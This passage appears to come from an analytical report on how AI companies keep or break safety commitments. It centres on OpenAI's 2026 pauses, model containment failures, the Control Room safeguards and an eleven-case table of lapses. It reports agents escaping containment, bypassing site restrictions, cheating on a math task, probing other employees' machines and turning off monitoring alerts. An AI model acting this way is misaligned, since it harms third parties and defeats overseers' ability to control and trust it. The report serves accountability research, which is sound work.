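Most of the changes had more immediate causes than criticism. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework already restricted development at that level, so part of the slowdown may have been OpenAI keeping an existing promise. A company has little reason to credit its critics, but OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the attack, before public pressure had much time to build.

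In September, OpenAI began the second pause on the day of the escape, about five days before it told the public, so criticism of that escape can't have caused the pause. OpenAI said it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Critics may have made it more willing to act on a bad result, but no public evidence shows what it would have done with less criticism.

The effect of legal exposure is harder to isolate. California's investigation began in August and could have influenced every later decision. But the state issued its subpoena after both pauses had begun and a day after newspapers reported the cancellation, and it sued only after OpenAI announced offline training and Control Room. The suit still gives the company a strong reason to keep those safeguards.

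Criticism was probably the main reason OpenAI disclosed incidents. According to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, evidence emerged in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Later that month, the public learned that an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June. The Australian authorities had not heard about it until September. On September 25, OpenAI published reports on other incidents, including one in which a model had publicly posted a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a math task. Outside pressure is also the most likely reason OpenAI invited embedded assessors, although the attack had shown that it needed them.

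### The sceptics and OpenAI's answer

Several researchers welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that OpenAI alone had made the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the cancellation "great news" but wanted independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the behavior it was testing for. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

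David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

The reply is true in that OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice in two months, but both pauses came after models had escaped, which is compatible with Robinson's criticism. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted on a warning from its tests before any customer had the model. Robinson's view deserves weight because he saw how the company prepared its safety reports, though one person's account can't establish what the whole company is like.

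OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. In a proposal on December 1, it said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In September it had written that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star". That wording gives outsiders little basis for holding the company accountable if it resumes a run without a full safety case.

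### Fixes that rest on OpenAI's word

Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but they can't check the test results that OpenAI gives as the reason. They know even less about the pauses, because OpenAI announced the dates and the types of work it had stopped, but nobody outside the company has published records, such as logs of its chip use, that would confirm them. The same is true of the removal of live internet access and the 35-second limit.

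Even when OpenAI publishes evidence, it often comes from the company's own tests. In one case, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. In one of the missed cases, a model had, without good reason, connected to other running machines and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. Another reviewer might have rated that as more serious, particularly after the Hugging Face incident.

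METR is in the best position to check the new safeguards because of its embedded work at OpenAI. A useful report would state whether Control Room has ever had to stop a real run and how long that took.

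## What separates the lapses that persisted from those that were fixed?

In a comparison of eleven cases from 2023 to 2026, companies fixed four lapses. Each fix delayed a launch by at most a few days, and no government obstructed it. No company has yet shown a lasting fix where compliance would delay a launch by weeks or require a large amount of computing power. Precise wording, visibility and legal penalties explain less of the difference than one might expect. With only eleven cases, however, a single different outcome could weaken the pattern.

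### Eleven cases and six features

A lapse persisted if it recurred after public criticism or remains unremedied. Seven of the eleven cases persisted.

Compliance delays a release by days if the company only has to finish a document, share a model earlier or hold back an update, and by weeks if it has to test for longer or stop training. A promise is precise if two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the company had kept it. A breach is visible at once if outsiders can notice it within days without a leak. Someone can impose a cost if they can fine the company, sue it or stop buying from it. Bad publicity doesn't count, because every case in the table attracted some.

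| Case | Delay to a release | Precise promise? | Visible at once? | Renewed by each release? | Who can impose a cost | Outside control? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Days | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody | No | Fixed |
| OpenAI: no card for GPT-4.1 | Days | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody | No | Unremedied |
| Eight Seoul signatories: no full safety framework | None | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody | No | Unremedied |
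| OpenAI: 20% compute pledge | None, but uses chips | No | No | No | Nobody | No | Unremedied |
| OpenAI: short testing | Weeks | No | No | Yes | Nobody | No | Recurred |
| Google: AISI's access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Days | No | No | Yes | Nobody | No | Fixed |
| Anthropic: AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 | Days | No | No | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Recurred, then fixed |
| OpenAI: missing risk tiers | Days | No | Yes | Yes | State | No | Unremedied |
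| OpenAI: exit agreements | None | No promise | No | No | Regulator | No | Fixed |
| OpenAI: flattering GPT-4o | Days | No | Yes | Yes | Customers | No | Fixed |
| OpenAI: containment of models | Weeks | Yes | No | Yes, by each training run | State | No | Recurred |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The compute pledge contains a number but isn't precise, because OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. Anthropic's case counts as persistent because the company withheld Mythos 5.1 two years after it was criticized over Claude 3, although it very probably gave AISI its next model. GPT-4.1 belongs in the table only if OpenAI's promise covered it, which is the less natural reading of the promise.

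The outcome for the risk tiers is the least certain. OpenAI's first chance to include them after the complaint was the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's ratings under the Preparedness Framework: "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical dangers and for AI self-improvement. The review lists no section on risk tiers or loss of control, but Mowshowitz skipped routine material, so the card may contain more. The self-improvement rating also covers part of what the loss-of-control tiers were for.

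### What each feature predicts

If a feature explains why lapses persist, companies should have fixed noticeably more lapses on one side of it than on the other.

| Feature | Expected effect | Fixed with the feature | Fixed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance delays a release | Lapse persists | 3 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Precise promise | Lapse gets fixed | 0 of 2 | 3 of 8 |
| Visible at once | Lapse gets fixed | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
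| Renewed by each release | Lapse persists | 3 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Someone can impose a cost | Lapse gets fixed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 7 |
| Outside control | Outcome follows the other party | 0 of 1 | 4 of 10 |

The row on precision leaves out the exit agreements because OpenAI had made no promise about them. No single feature separates the two groups, and most make almost no difference.

### Launch dates and the cost of complying

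Companies fixed lapses about as often when compliance would delay a release as when it wouldn't. The length of the delay seems to matter more, since companies fixed three of the six lapses where compliance takes days and neither of the two where it takes weeks.

An economic model helps explain why companies resist longer delays. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two profit-maximizing firms developing AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. In the cooperative outcome, the trailing firm always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied, both pause as long as they are not too far beyond the safe level. But it is also stable for both firms to keep racing, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. So a company can profit from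 pausing only if it expects its rival to cooperate.

The model contains no data on actual companies, and launch pressure alone wouldn't predict OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation avoided a new lapse rather than fixing an old one, and OpenAI had another flagship ready within weeks. Still, no outsider had forced it to give up the release.

Comparing two parts of the same White House commitment gives better evidence on incentives. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories had reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, but only five had reported safety evaluations that addressed severe risks. Neither part has a deadline or penalty, and a company can meet both in one document. However, capability results help sell the model, and safety evaluations cost more to run, so the gap probably reflects both the reward and the effort.

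Mamirov and colleagues found a similar, smaller gap in 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% included performance metrics, but about 65% included safety evaluations, and those were often superficial. The researchers blame competitive pressure, limited accountability, competing documentation standards, and poor coordination between engineering, safety and communications teams. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them, and the last is hard to check from outside.

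### Does precise wording help?

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. But both of the precise promises in the table concerned lapses that persisted.

The eight Seoul signatories without a full safety framework missed a fixed deadline. They include all three Chinese companies that signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Their omission was also visible, and publishing a framework wouldn't have delayed a release. OpenAI set a time limit for pausing a misbehaving training run and, within weeks, missed it by about two hours. In two cases not listed in the table, xAI broke its numerical limit on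 lying one week after publishing it, and Anthropic lengthened a testing interval after missing it by three days.

Precise promises are more likely to appear in a list of lapses because it is easier to tell when a company has broken one, so this list doesn't show that companies keep vague promises more often. OpenAI relied on vague wording to defend itself in two of the cases that persisted, the GPT-4.1 card and the missing risk tiers. But Google had a similar defense for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and it still published the card for its next flagship model on time.

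### Visible breaches and hidden ones

Visibility is not enough to get a lapse fixed, as missing system cards show. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card five days after Fortune reported criticism of the late one for Deep Research. The exit agreements, by contrast, stayed secret until Vox obtained them, and OpenAI changed them within six days.

Every hidden lapse in the table eventually became public, however, so the comparison can't show what happens to lapses that stay hidden. The containment failures suggest there could be many such lapses. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

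Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not solve this, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see non-public records, including how a company allocates its computing power. They also warn that developers can now substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A company could therefore let in outside assessors and still keep a particular lapse hidden.

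### Duties that return with each release

When a duty recurs with every model release, a company that has neglected it may fail again, but it also gets regular chances to show that it has changed. Google fixed two lapses at once when it released its next flagship model. OpenAI has no similar opportunity with its compute pledge, because the team that asked for the chips no longer exists. A single act can still fully repair some lapses, as OpenAI's letters to former employees did.

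The table can't separate any effect of a recurring duty from that of launch delays. In all eight cases where compliance takes days or weeks, the duty also returns with each release or training run, and in the other three neither is true.

### Penalties so far

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if they want to. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, supports part of this argument by comparing six ways of governing AI. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices as strong on accountability because the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorization. In the same comparison, AI developers' voluntary commitments fail on accountability and on three of the other five criteria.

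Accountability in that comparison has three parts: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, some body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that none of the three works for the voluntary commitments. However, one person assigned all the ratings. The weakest rules in the sample also govern the most capable systems, as Rost acknowledges, so the comparison can't show whether weak rules or more capable systems cause the failures.

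In the table, companies fixed half of the lapses where someone could impose consequences, compared with two of the seven where nobody could. They fixed only one of the three where a regulator or state had legal power to act. OpenAI fixed its exit agreements, but California's powers didn't stop the disputed omissions under SB 53 or the second containment failure.

Some lapses may have persisted because the penalties are small and slow. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, Xinhua reports. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The state is also seeking a court order and the loss of profits, either of which could cost OpenAI far more, but no court has ruled. California is also still working out how to apply SB 53, and its choices could affect AI rules elsewhere,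 according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

OpenAI did meet one deadline that a state could enforce. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation had a year to appoint a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. It named Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since it left the foundation with only two such directors out of 11. This fits the idea that enforceable deadlines work, but appointing a director is easy, and OpenAI had also published the framework it promised at Seoul, even though it faced no penalty for failing to do so.

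### When a government controls the outcome

Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 is the only case where another party, the White House, clearly influenced the decision, and the outcome largely followed its wishes. After the White House dropped its objection to early British testing, AISI's findings appeared in the November cards for both Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even so, OpenAI included AISI's tests of alignment and monitoring in its card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without them, so the White House may not have determined what every company did. A single case can show that a government can block compliance, but not how often this explains a lapse.

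### Which combination fits best?

In these eleven cases, lapses were no more likely to persist when a recurring duty competed with a launch date and nobody could penalize the company. Five cases fit that description: the two missing or late cards, the short testing and the two failures to give AISI early access. Three of those five persisted, as did four of the other six. The combination is an intuitive explanation for why lapses persist, and it fits the short testing well, but it doesn't explain why Google changed its conduct twice.

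The cost of compliance and control over the outcome fit the cases better together than either does alone. The four lapses that were expensive to fix or partly outside the company's control all persisted: the compute pledge, the short testing, containment and AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. The other seven were inexpensive to fix and within the company's control, and companies fixed four of them. Predicting a fix for those seven and persistence for the rest is right in eight of the eleven cases, only one more than predicting that every lapse would persist.

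All four lapses that were fixed were cheap to fix, so low cost looks closer to a necessary condition for a fix than a sufficient one. If the four fixes had been spread at random across the eleven cases, all four would have been cheap ones about 11% of the time. That figure understates the role of chance, because cost was the best fit among several explanations tried on the same table.

The explanation fails for three lapses that were easy to fix but persisted: the missing GPT-4.1 system card, the missing risk tiers, and the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul but did not publish. OpenAI disputed that it was obliged to do more in the first two cases, and most of the companies without a framework receive much less attention than OpenAI or Google. These reasons are plausible, but they come from looking at the exceptions afterwards.

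Differences between companies may matter too. Google's late card and OpenAI's missing one are coded identically on all six features but had opposite outcomes, so the features can't explain the difference. The California Department of Justice blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Such a culture might explain why OpenAI fixed only two of its seven lapses in the table, while Google fixed both of its lapses. But it can't explain why OpenAI corrected its exit agreements and the flattering GPT-4o within days but left the other five lapses unfixed. Google's two fixes also came with the same launch and may have resulted from one decision.

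Some lapses may persist because nobody knows how to fix them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A company willing to spend weeks on containment could still fail if its models keep getting better at escaping. Publishing a system card on time poses no comparable technical problem, so the lapses in the table that are expensive to fix may also be the hardest to fix.

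### What a different coding would change

The risk tiers are a good case to recode, because the full GPT-6.2 Astra card could settle their outcome. If the card contains a complete loss-of-control assessment and the missing tiers, the lapse would count as fixed. Companies would then have fixed five of the seven lapses that were within their control and cheap to fix, and the explanation based on cost and control would fit nine cases instead of eight. The result for legal powers would change more, from one fix in three cases to two in three, so whether the table makes the law look weak or fairly effective depends on one disputed document.

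If OpenAI's new containment controls hold through its next large training runs, the company will have fixed a lapse even though doing so took weeks of work and two pauses. That would change the main result, since it would no longer seem that companies fix lapses only when this takes little work or disruption. The state's lawsuit would be one possible reason for the fix, alongside OpenAI's own interest in not losing control of its models again.

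The sample is biased by how the cases became known, and better coding can't correct that. Journalists and campaigners found most of them, and seven of the eleven concern OpenAI, which attracts unusually close coverage. The table omits lapses that companies quietly corrected before anyone complained, as well as lapses that never became public. Some of those quiet corrections might have been expensive, which would weaken the link between low cost and repair.
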